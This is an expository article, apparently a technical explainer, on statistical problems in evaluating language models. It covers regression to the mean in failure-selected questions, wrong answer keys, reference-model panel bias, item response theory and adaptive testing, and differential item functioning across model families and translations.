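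| Chance of a right answer | Questions | Wrong in the first run | Of those, right in a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 50 | 45 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 170 (57%) |

The model scores 0% on the 300 selected questions in the first run and 57% in the second, although the model has not changed. This is regression to the mean, in which results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time.

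A developer who tried a useless remedy between the two runs might conclude that it had fixed 170 failures. If a different remedy brought the score to 65%, its real gain would be about 8 percentage points. The same problem affects tests of search and document use, because a model that answers failed questions correctly when given documents might have answered some of them correctly on a second attempt without documents.

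The developer can avoid this mistake by selecting questions on one run and then comparing two fresh runs, one with the remedy and one without. Selecting only questions the model has missed more than once helps less than one might expect. If the example model has to miss a question twice, 130 questions remain, only five of them from the easier group. The model would still score 52% on a third attempt, because nearly all of them are questions it gets right half the time.

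Some testers remove the randomness by always taking the model's most probable answer. A second run then gives the same answers and the same score of 0%, but chance can still enter through the wording of the prompt. Many of the errors in Simhi and colleagues' tests changed when the wording did. A fair baseline should therefore include harmless changes of wording. SEA is partly protected because it requires the model to fail most of 25 questions about a paragraph.

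### Failures due to wrong answer keys

A failure can also be the benchmark's fault. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to have failed. Let *b* be the share of questions with bad keys and *a* the model's accuracy on sound questions. If the model never matches a bad key, the share of its apparent failures that come from bad keys is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)).

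The table applies this to 1,000 questions, of which 3% have bad keys.

| Accuracy on sound questions | Real failures | Bad keys | Share of apparent failures from bad keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 291 | 30 | 9% |
| 95% | 48.5 | 30 | 38% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 30 | 76% |

The number of bad answer keys is constant, but a better model makes fewer real mistakes, so bad keys account for more of its apparent failures. Even a perfect model would score only about 62% on a test built from the failures of the model with 95% accuracy.

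For a carefully made benchmark, it is realistic to expect 3% of questions to have a flaw in the wording or the answer key. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Two people, working independently, had to agree on each answer. A third person then answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and 56 of those answers appeared not to match the key. The researchers traced 15 of the mismatches to the automatic grader, 13 to the third person's mistakes, and 28 to problems with the question or its key, such as ambiguous wording or sources that disagree.

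The assumption that a model never matches a bad key is somewhat too strong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, studied benchmarks in which a model chooses the better of several responses. Most models trained specifically to make such judgments agreed with about 38% of the keys the researchers identified as wrong. At that rate of agreement, the share of apparent failures due to bad keys at 95% accuracy would fall from 38% to 28%. One model agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, which may mean that its training data included benchmark questions or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

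Land and Bikel also offer a way to find bad answer keys. On a sound question, stronger models should agree with the key more often than weaker ones, but if the key is bad, they should agree with it less often. They fitted both patterns to the answers of 114 models on about 19,000 questions, and ranked the questions by how much better the bad-key pattern fitted. Of the top 200, 95% had wrong keys.

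GPT-5.4 made that judgment by combining the assessments of several strong models, so the check isn't fully independent of the models whose disagreement flagged the questions. A much simpler ranking, by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, reached 91.5%.

Three causes came up repeatedly when the researchers inspected the flagged questions:

- A mechanical rule had decided which answer was correct, for example because it met a formatting requirement.
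- The benchmark had copied a mistake from an older one. Errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappeared this way.
- The question had no single best answer.

Someone who builds a test from failures has a fairly short list to check. In the example with 95% accuracy, they would review about 79 apparent failures instead of all 1,000 questions. To compare models, they should review every model's failures, because correcting only one model's failures would raise its score more than the others'.

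### One model's failures as a test for others

Benchmark developers also often use a model's failures to keep a test difficult. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. It contains 437 questions that remained after its developers discarded those that the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and another 380 that they wrote afterward without this filter. It reports results for the two parts separately.

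*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that later GPT-3 models did much better on the unfiltered part than on the filtered part. The filtered questions may be harder for every model, so this gap alone doesn't show that the filter was unfair to GPT-3 models. A better test is whether their scores fall more on the filtered questions than those of other models with similar ability. Nobody can repeat the original selection because the model used for filtering is no longer available.

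SimpleQA used a looser rule. Question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4 from different dates, and continued with a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Toward the end, the developers replaced one of the four models with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier. Wei and colleagues also tested several Claude models to check that the questions weren't hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right, compared with 38% for GPT-4o.

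This shows that the questions are hard for other models too, but not that the filter affected all the models equally. GPT-4o might have had a larger lead without the filter. Claude also declined 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined 1%. On the questions each model attempted, Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38%.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the reference model directly by filtering four datasets with each of 18 models in turn. Two datasets had questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and two were multiple-choice tests of common sense.

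Their procedure is a version of an algorithm called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on the reference model's internal representations of the examples, discards the examples that most classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest.

Stronger reference models generally produced harder sets for every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would score about 33%. The models' ranking changed with the choice of reference model. Nearly every model fell several places when the researchers filtered the questions with a model built on the same base as its own, and none rose.

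Phang and colleagues suggest that some of the reordering was noise. When all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few answers can move a model several places. But noise can't easily explain why models consistently lost rank on sets filtered with their own base model.

The filtered sets also contained more examples on which human annotators disagreed, and the effect was larger with stronger reference models. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. One would expect this pattern if disputed labels make up a growing share of the failures as models improve.

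The models in that study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and researchers had trained each one specifically for the task. The sizes of the effects may therefore be quite different in current models, though the mechanism doesn't depend on a model's age.

### Why a model's vote cannot raise its score

Using several reference models should reduce the influence of any one of them. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) works out what happens to a model that is one of the references. Suppose four models, A to D, answer each question, and the benchmark keeps the question if fewer than two of them are right.

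| How many of B, C and D are right | A is wrong | A is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | Kept |
| One | Kept | Removed |
| Two or three | Removed | Removed |

A's answer matters only when exactly one of the other three is right. In that case, the benchmark keeps the question if A gets it wrong and removes it if A gets it right.

Suppose B, C and D all miss the same 60 questions, and A gets 15 of those right. On another 40 questions, exactly one of the three is right, and A gets 20 right. The benchmark keeps the first 60 questions and the 20 from the second group that A missed, so A scores 15 out of 80, or 19%.

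Suppose an outside model, E, takes A's place on the panel. E also gets half of the 40 questions right, but its successes are unrelated to A's. The benchmark again keeps 80 questions, including the 20 that E missed. A gets 10 of those right, so its score rises to 25 out of 80, or 31%.

Li proves the general result. Let *s* be A's score when it votes and *s*′ its score when E votes instead. Let *n* be the number of questions kept with A on the panel, *e* the number kept only with A, and *l* the number kept only with E. A gets all of the first group wrong and all of the second group right. It follows that

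*s*′ − *s* = [*e s*′ + *l*(1 − *s*′)] / *n*,

which can't be negative. In the example, *e* and *l* are both 10, and the formula gives 10/80, or 12.5 percentage points. The result holds for any panel size and any threshold, provided that the benchmark scores the same answers that it used as votes. A model's own vote can lower its score or leave it unchanged, but it can't help.

The size of the penalty depends on the benchmark and the panel. Li drew random panels of models from stored results for MMLU and for BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and applied selection rules from real benchmarks. BigCodeBench-Hard kept tasks that fewer than half of a panel solved, along with other criteria, and MMLU-Pro dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly.

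| Benchmark | Models on the panel | Average penalty for a member |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 points |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 points |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 points |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 points |

On BigCodeBench, the penalty was roughly inversely proportional to the number of panel members. On MMLU, it fell more slowly as the panel grew. A loss of four to six points could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models.

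### How far the penalty reaches

Scoring a fresh set of answers removes the guarantee that a vote can't help, and it should also remove the part of the penalty that comes from bad luck. Li's closest test of this used BigCodeBench's two prompt formats, one with detailed documentation for each task and one with a short instruction. When panels of eight voted using their answers to the detailed format, members lost 1.24 points on the short format, compared with 4.05 on the answers used for voting. Across panel sizes, about a third of the penalty carried over.

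A new run with the same prompt would probably preserve more than a third, since a change of format also changes which tasks a model fails. The part that remains reflects real, lasting weaknesses. Even if a second run corrects for luck, the test is still slanted against panel members, because it selects for their lasting weaknesses and not for those of other models.

Related models share some of these weaknesses. Li compared panels of eight in which four members came from one line of models with panels in which only one did. The line's other models, which had not voted, scored 0.66 points lower on the questions chosen by the concentrated panels, relative to similar models from unaffected lines. The effect was detectable for six of the seven lines, but small. (A question can also favor one family of models for reasons unrelated to any panel, which psychologists call differential item functioning.)

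Li examined how systems ranked on the MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro, which were filtered using a panel of eight models, including four Llama-2 models. Of 2,775 pairs of systems, 261 had a different order on these questions than on all the MMLU questions, compared with 16–39 pairs for random subsets of the same size. Most of the extra changes involved systems that scored near the 25% expected from guessing. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, within the range of 1–8 for random subsets.

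The exceptions came mainly from the Llama-2 line. When Li added 79 systems derived from the panel's members, 36 pairs clearly reversed order. In each pair, the system that fell behind was descended from Llama-2.

These results need some caution because Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing them, and because reviewers had removed questions from MMLU-Pro, so the panel can't account for all of them. Still, the findings fit Phang and colleagues' explanation of their unstable rankings. A panel seems unlikely to change the order of unrelated models that score well above chance, but it can be unfair to its own members and models derived from them.

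A filter can also work in a model's favor. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) treated a refusal as a good answer to a harmful medical request. They kept a request only if at least two of five models refused it, so the filter selected for good answers from those models. They then checked whether models from the same five families had an advantage by comparing 15 of them with three models from other families.

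| Models | Average safety score (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Claude | 8.81 |
| GPT | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 6.27 |
| Three models from other families | 6.17 |
| Gemini | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 5.62 |

The overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.30). Liu and colleagues conclude that the high scores of Claude and GPT more likely reflect better safety training than an advantage from the filter. This is plausible because two of the five families scored below the outside models.

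But three outside models are too few to rule out a meaningful advantage. The researchers used a second method to estimate the difference at 0.03 to 2.11 points, a range that just excludes zero. The comparison also can't separate the filter's effect from real differences in safety. Repeating the selection without one family's vote, as Li did with individual models, would be a more direct test.

### Choosing a panel and reporting its effects

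A larger panel reduces the penalty each member takes from its own vote. It does less to reduce the penalty from related models' votes, because a larger random panel also tends to include more models from the same line. In Li's data, the other members of a model's line added as much as 0.25 points to its penalty on BigCodeBench and as much as 1.26 points on MMLU, and this part did not shrink along with the part from the model's own vote.

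Choosing reference models from different model lines reduces the disadvantage for any one line, though Li didn't test whether it produces a more accurate ranking. Phang and colleagues also suggested combining several reference models, but pointed out that this wouldn't solve the problem of disputed labels, because all of their reference models selected too many questions with such labels.

Li recommends that benchmark developers name the panel's members and their model lines, state the rule for choosing questions and how it handles ties, and keep the results for each question. They should also report the scores of panel members and related models separately from the others. If the same answers are used to choose the questions and to score the models, readers then know that a member's own vote can only have lowered its score.

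Evaluators can also choose the questions using models from half of the developers and score only models from the other half. No model is then scored on questions that its own wrong answers helped select, although its score may still be lower if a close relative from a developer in the first half was used to choose them. Swapping the halves would give every model a score, but models in different halves would have answered different questions.

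## Comparing models that answered different questions

When two models answer different questions, the one with the better score may have had easier questions. Suppose a pool has 100 questions. Model A knows 80 of them, and model B knows 40 of those 80. With a new prompt, A gets 8 of its 80 wrong and B gets 2 of its 40 wrong. Only one of A's errors is on a question that B also knows. Neither model correctly answers any question it doesn't know.

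| Questions scored | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool, right answers | 72 of 100 (72%) | 38 of 100 (38%) | A |
| Each model's own known questions, errors | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | B |
| Questions both models know, errors | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | A |

Results on the whole question pool show which model gives more right answers under the new prompt. Results on the questions each model knows show how consistently that model answers, and results on the questions both models know show which does better on the same material.

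B has the lower error rate on its own known questions only because A had 40 further questions to get wrong. A made seven errors on those (17.5%), while B had no chance to make any. (With counts this small, a real difference of one error would mean nothing, so it is better to imagine the same percentages in a pool of many thousands.)

### Scoring only the shared questions

Keeping only the questions that every model in the comparison knows is the simplest remedy, but it can use up much of the pool.

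*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A Phi model got 3,253 right and a DeepSeek model got 3,239, but only one of them was right on 2,158 questions. Both were therefore right on (3,253 + 3,239 − 2,158) / 2 = 2,167 questions, or 38%. The paper uses this pair to show how much models with similar totals can differ, so a typical pair may have more correct answers in common.

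With more models, the size of the shared set depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. The rough estimates in the table below assume that the chance of a randomly chosen model knowing a question follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) across the question pool. The distribution is fitted to the figures for one and two models. The figures for TriviaQA and Natural Questions start from the overlaps between Simhi and colleagues' three small models.

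| Pool | One model | Two models | Five models | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| BBH | 56% | 38% | 17% | 8% |
| Natural Questions | 32% | 25% | 18% | 15% |

These estimates treat the models as interchangeable, so a single weak model could shrink the set much further.

The remaining questions are also unusually easy. Calderon and colleagues measured Gemini 3 Pro's recall at 85% for popular facts and 63% for rare ones. If five models had these rates and failed independently, 44% of the popular facts and 10% of the rare ones would remain. If popular facts made up half of the original pool, they would make up 82% of the shared set. That set is fair to all five models, but it provides little evidence about how they handle rare facts, where a change of prompt may cause most of its errors. In the opening example, seven of A's eight errors were on questions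 that the shared set leaves out.

### Weighting the results

Testers can keep more questions if they sort them by type and give each type the same weight for every model. Statisticians call this standardization. If type *t* makes up a share *w*ₜ of the mix the tester cares about, and a model correctly answers a share *r*ₜ of its questions of that type, its score is the sum of *w*ₜ*r*ₜ over all types.

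| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Raw score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82% | 70% |
| D | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67% | 77.5% |

Model D is better at both types of question, but its raw score is 15 points lower because most of its questions were hard. Weighting the two types equally puts it ahead.

Weighting can't help if a model has no questions of some type. In the opening example, a tester can adjust A's error rate to B's mix of questions, which gives 2.5%. The tester can't adjust B's error rate to A's mix, because B knew none of the other 40 questions and so has no error rate for them.

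The types also have to capture the differences between questions that affect scores. Li compared the MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro with sets of MMLU questions matched on subject and, within each subject, on eight bands of estimated difficulty. Some systems unrelated to the filtering panel still scored up to two percentage points higher on the matched sets.

Estimates of difficulty usually come from other models' failures, so they can reflect weaknesses specific to those models. *RankLLM* (2026) divides a question's difficulty among the models that failed it, with larger shares for models that are more competent and fail less often. The paper also checks whether a single family of models could make a question look hard. In a pool of 30 models, one family accounted for more than 90% of the difficulty of only 246 out of 35,550 questions. Such extreme cases were therefore rare, but a family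 could distort a question's difficulty with a smaller share.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory uses a continuous scale of difficulty instead of separate types. The version Hofmann and colleagues use has two parameters for each question and one for each model. The probability that the model answers the question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* (theta) is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of being right. The question's discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. On a question with *b* = 0, a model with *θ* = 1 has a 73% chance if *a* = 1 and an 88% chance if *a* = 2. If *a* is close to zero, strong models do hardly better than weak ones, which is often a sign that the answer key is wrong.

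The probabilities depend only on the difference between *θ* and *b*. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave them unchanged, so testers choose the zero point by convention, often as the average ability.

To calibrate a pool, testers collect answers from many models and estimate *a* and *b* for every question. To test a new model, they keep those values fixed and find the *θ* that best fits its answers. The new model doesn't have to answer every question in the pool.

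Some answers tell the tester more about ability than others. The standard measure is the Fisher information,

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*).

A question gives the most information when the model has a 50% chance of getting it right (*P* = 0.5). The information is then *a*²/4, which is 1.0 for a question with *a* = 2. If the model has a 95% chance of getting that same question right, the information falls to 0.19. An adaptive test therefore asks the unused question with the most information at the current estimate of *θ*, updates the estimate and repeats.

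### An adaptive test by hand

The following pool has five calibrated questions.

| Question | *a* | *b* | Information at *θ* = 0 | Information at *θ* = 0.52 | Information at *θ* = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | **1.00** | used | used |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.56 | **0.55** |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | **0.80** | used |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

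Before the test, the tester assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without some starting assumption, a model that got its first question right would have an infinite estimated ability. With this one, the most probable ability after any set of answers satisfies

*θ* = sum of *a*(*u* − *P*) over the questions asked,

where *u* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

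1. At *θ* = 0, question 2 has the most information. The model gets it right. The equation becomes *θ* = 2(1 − *P*), with *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*θ*)), and trying a few values gives *θ* ≈ 0.52.
2. Question 3 is now the closest in difficulty, but question 4 has more information because it discriminates better. The model gets question 4 wrong, and the estimate falls to 0.31.
3. Question 3 now has the most information. The model gets it right, and the estimate rises to 0.58.

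The standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(1 + total information), where the 1 comes from the starting assumption. It has fallen from 1 to 0.57 after three questions, which is still far too large to separate similar models.

A weaker model that missed question 2 would have moved on to question 1 instead of question 4. The two models would answer different questions, but their ability estimates would be on the same scale. With *a* = 2, a model with *θ* = 0.5 should get about 88% right on questions with *b* = −0.5 and about 12% right on questions with *b* = 1.5. Scores of 88% on the easier set and 12% on the harder set are therefore evidence of the same ability.

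This only works under several assumptions:

- A single ability determines how likely a model is to get each question right.
- For models of the same ability, getting one question right doesn't make another right answer more likely. Questions about the same passage often violate this.
- The curve has the right shape. The two-parameter curve falls to zero for very weak models, although a guesser would get a quarter of four-option questions right. A three-parameter version adds a minimum success rate for each question.
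- Each question has the same *a* and *b* for every model.

The last assumption is a form of measurement invariance. A test violates invariance when people from different populations are identical in what it is supposed to measure but get different scores, according to a review cited in Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning*. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (May 2025) observed that item response theory could put humans and language models on one scale even when they answer different questions, but that researchers had hardly used it this way.

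### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues published Fluid Benchmarking, their adaptive method, in September 2025. They calibrated six benchmarks separately on the answers of 102 pretrained models. They then tested six other models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, at 61–94 checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training). They looked at three measures of quality:

- **Validity:** how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank by accuracy on another benchmark that is meant to test the same ability.
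- **Variance:** how much the score moves up and down between checkpoints, relative to its overall change during training.
- **Saturation:** how steadily the score changes with further training, as a rank correlation. A low value suggests that the benchmark can no longer show progress.

To separate the effects of scoring and selection, they also scored random sets of questions in two ways, by accuracy and by estimated ability.

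| Questions | Method | Rank distance (lower is better) | Variation (lower is better) | Correlation with training (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random, accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Random, ability | 14.1 | 18.2 | 0.48 |
| 10 | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.76 |
| 100 | Random, accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| 100 | Random, ability | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| 100 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |
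| 500 | Random, accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
| 500 | Random, ability | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| 500 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.3 | 4.9 | 0.88 |
| All | Accuracy | 9.1 | 23.8 | 0.85 |

With 500 questions, choosing them for each model improved the rank distance by only 0.1 over a random set scored the same way. Most of the gain in validity came from accounting for the questions' difficulty and discrimination, which a tester can also do with a fixed set. Choosing questions for each model mattered more for short tests, but it roughly halved the variation even with 500 questions.

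The high variation for the full benchmarks is odd, because asking more questions should reduce noise. This may be because the measure divides by the overall change in the score, so a training run with almost no net change can have a very large value and dominate the average. The size of Fluid Benchmarking's advantage over full-benchmark accuracy may therefore be misleading, although the method also did better on the other two measures.

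Fluid Benchmarking also beat five earlier methods that select a fixed subset. Two of them, metabench and tinyBenchmarks, already used item response theory. Of the five, metabench came closest on validity. Using an average of 143 questions per benchmark, it had a rank distance of 8.7, compared with 8.6 for Fluid Benchmarking with the same number. But its variation was 17.9, compared with 5.5 for Fluid Benchmarking. With 100 questions, tinyBenchmarks had a rank distance of 9.8 and a variation of 30.5, so estimating ability doesn't by itself make scores steady.

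Choosing informative questions also keeps out many mislabeled ones. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model's accuracy no longer clearly rose in the last 30% of training, but its estimated ability kept rising.

The method works less well for a model stronger than all those used for calibration. Such a model soon reaches the questions that none of them answered correctly. The calibration gives those questions practically the same difficulty, so the test can't distinguish a hard question from a harder one. Hofmann and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly with new models.

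A more basic limitation is that two of the three measures follow a single model through its training. They show whether the score behaves sensibly as that model improves, but not whether the questions are equally difficult for models from different developers.

### Questions that favor one family

If the discrimination parameter *a* is the same for all questions, item response theory ranks them in the same order of difficulty for every model. If *a* varies, the order can change with ability, but it is still the same for models of equal ability. With differential item functioning (DIF), the order can differ even between models of equal ability.

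*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, describes a standard way to test for it. The researchers sort the models into three bands by ability and, within each band, compare two groups of models on their odds of passing a question. In this invented example with two bands, the odds are the number of models that pass divided by the number that fail.

| Ability band | Family 1 | Family 2 | Ratio of the odds |
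|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 20 of 50 pass | 10 of 50 pass | (20/30) / (10/40) = 2.7 |
| Higher | 40 of 50 pass | 30 of 50 pass | (40/10) / (30/20) = 2.7 |

The ratio would be 1 if the question were equally hard for both families. Here it favors family 1 in both bands, so a difference in overall ability is unlikely to explain it. With many questions, some ratios will be large by chance, so the audit simulates 5,000 sets of results without any DIF to see how large the ratios get.

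Li summarizes a 2026 study by Hansol Lee and colleagues that compared models descended from Llama with models descended from Qwen. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions showed large DIF among models with the same total score. Two features of a question predicted which family it would favor. The researchers used these features to sort held-out questions from BBH and MuSR, another reasoning benchmark, and turned a near-tie between the families into a lead of 6–11 points for either one.

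An adaptive test has no protection against accidentally picking questions that favor one model family. Its scoring attributes every unexpected right answer to ability, so if most of the informative questions at some ability level favor Llama, the test will overestimate Llama models at that level.

However, matching models on total score can exaggerate DIF. Two families may have equal totals because one is better at mathematics and the other at history, and history questions will then seem to favor the second family. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) adjusted for this by letting models differ in many abilities before measuring the remaining DIF. They compared five families on five benchmarks.

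Zheng and Yang divided the models into two halves by the account that had uploaded them. They used the models in one half to find the questions with the least differential item functioning (DIF) and took scores from the models in the other half, then swapped the two halves. Within each subject and difficulty level, they kept the 50% of questions with the least DIF and weighted them to preserve the original mix. If 15 of a group's 30 questions remained, each counted twice.

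The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5–4.2% of all pairs of models from different families switched order. The results were very different for pairs whose full-benchmark scores were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF questions | Reversed on random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
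| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The random questions were equal in number and matched on subject and difficulty. A lead of under one point on MMLU-Pro barely predicts the order of two models on the low-DIF questions, since about half of the pairs would reverse if a lead on the full benchmark had no relation to that order.

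Family differences explain only part of this effect. On the same four benchmarks where it appeared, near-tied models from the same family also reversed order about 10 points more often than on random questions. Being from different families added 7–18 points. Zheng and Yang found that the low-DIF questions didn't help any one family on every benchmark, and that no broad type of content was more common among high-DIF questions, so a tester can't avoid the problem by leaving out a particular topic.

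The number of dimensions Zheng and Yang needed also matters for adaptive testing. Their procedure chose the simplest statistical model that predicted held-out answers about as well as the best one. The chosen model had 8 to 128 dimensions, depending on the benchmark and the half of the data. Hofmann and colleagues had tried two to five dimensions per benchmark and found no consistent improvement over one. They calibrated on 102 pretrained language models, while Zheng and Yang had thousands, including many fine-tuned versions, which provided much more data and probably more varied strengths. A single ability may summarize one of these populations reasonably well and the other poorly.

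### Models with opposite strengths

Luo and colleagues looked for differences between individual models instead of families. The method in their title, the latent space item response model (LSIRM), places every model and every question on a map. The log-odds of a right answer, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), are

*θ* + *β* − *d*,

where *β* is how easy the question is and *d* is the distance between the model and the question on the map. Two models with the same *θ* can therefore find different questions easy.

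On Web of Lies, a set of 250 yes-or-no questions in BBH, the model BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. No single ranking of the questions by difficulty fits both models. Most likely, BgGPT answered "Yes" to every question and Hebrew-Gemma answered "No" to every question, so the results are weak evidence about how well either model reasons.

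The totals for BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma differ by only six, but a short test could give them very different scores. If seven of ten questions had the answer "Yes," BgGPT would get seven right and Hebrew-Gemma three. An adaptive test would score that gap as a difference in ability.

Which answer was correct also affected results elsewhere in BBH. Luo and colleagues estimated how much this raised or lowered each model's score. Removing this effect moved the Phi model from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th, although the two models' accuracies were almost equal. The median model moved 61 places out of 1,348.

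The map helped predict which questions a model would get right, even after allowing for the task and the correct answer. In a separate group of 100 models, it reduced the average prediction error (log loss) on held-out answers from 0.354 to 0.332. The gain is modest, but it appeared in all ten tests, so some real differences between models remained after accounting for those two factors.

Adjusting statistically for such biases can make a ranking worse. In a smaller experiment, Luo and colleagues ranked 17 models on multiple-choice questions in two ways, by the probability of a label such as "B" and by the probability of the option's text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, which fell to 0.88 when the researchers adjusted the label-based ranking for the models' tendencies toward particular labels. If the tester wants to know how models choose between the options' texts, scoring the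 texts directly is safer.

### Translated questions

A question's difficulty can also change when it is translated. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) calibrated two translated benchmarks separately in each language, using about 100 models with under 20 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and a seven-language version of MMLU.

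Kendall's *W* measures how closely the languages agree on the order of difficulty. It is 1 if all the languages have the same order, and would average 1/11, or 0.09, for 11 unrelated orders. For MGSM it was 0.54, so difficulty carried over only in part between languages. For discrimination, *W* was only 0.19.

Dhar and colleagues also tested individual questions for DIF, after allowing for some languages being harder overall. They found that 48% of the MGSM questions and 32% of the MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For these questions, the average shift was equivalent to about 38 percentage points in the chance of a right answer.

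This is evidence about translations, not about different models answering the same text. But it does mean a tester can't safely use values calibrated in English for the same questions in Swahili. Adaptive tests may be especially vulnerable, because they choose questions partly by *a*², and discrimination (*a*) was the least stable parameter. The researchers used one language's values to choose half of the MMLU questions in another. The median correlation between rankings on that half and the full ranking was 0.88 when they used difficulty alone, and 0.78 when they also used discrimination.

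### What one ability score leaves out

Suppose that none of these problems occurs and the estimated ability is perfectly accurate. It still doesn't show which facts a model knows. Rearranging the equation from the adaptive test gives

*θ* + sum of *aP* = sum of *au*.

The left side depends only on the ability and the questions' parameters, so the model's answers affect the estimate only through the sum on the right. If every question has the same discrimination, that sum is proportional to the number of right answers. Two models with equal totals on the same questions then have the same *θ* even if they know different facts, just as students in different knowledge states can get the same test score. Item response theory gives both models the same chance of knowing any particular fact, even when only one of them knows it.

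This loss is acceptable for ranking models by overall ability, but not for choosing questions that a particular model knows. If a tester picks 100 questions that a model should have a 95% chance of knowing, about five will be questions it doesn't know. As with a known set borrowed from another model, the model could easily make just as many errors under a new prompt on questions it does know, and the tester can't use the ability score to distinguish the two kinds of error. To distinguish them, the tester has to ask the model each question under the original prompt.

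A single score can even hide a decline. Hofmann and colleagues first fitted one ability across all six benchmarks. The model Amber-6.7B became less accurate on TruthfulQA during training, but its estimated ability on that benchmark rose because the fit gave more weight to the questions that followed the general trend. They therefore estimated a separate ability for each benchmark.

Separate benchmarks don't completely solve this, because a single question can require several abilities. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) gives an example from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, in which a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber. The question tests for age bias, but a model also has to keep track of who is who, so a wrong answer could come from bias or from confusing the two people.

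*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a profile of skills for each model instead of a single ability. A table lists which skills each question requires. A model that has all of them should get the question right unless it slips, and a model that lacks any of them can only guess. If a question requires both arithmetic and date reasoning, a model that excels at arithmetic but can't reason about dates still has to guess.

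Such a profile is closer to a knowledge state, and it works well when many questions depend on the same few skills. It is much less useful for isolated facts. If a model knows who wrote one novel, that is weak evidence that it knows who wrote another, so a profile that predicted every answer would need nearly as many entries as there are facts.

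## Contamination and training cutoffs

A fixed set gives every model the same questions, but some models may have seen more of them in training. Suppose models A and B each get 60% of unseen questions right and 95% of questions in their training data. If A has seen 10 of a benchmark's 100 questions and B has seen 50, A should score about 63.5% and B about 77.5%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from B having seen more of the questions.

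### Five types of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by what reaches the model and which precaution would stop it.

| Type | What reaches the model | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, even reworded or translated | Keep the test private |
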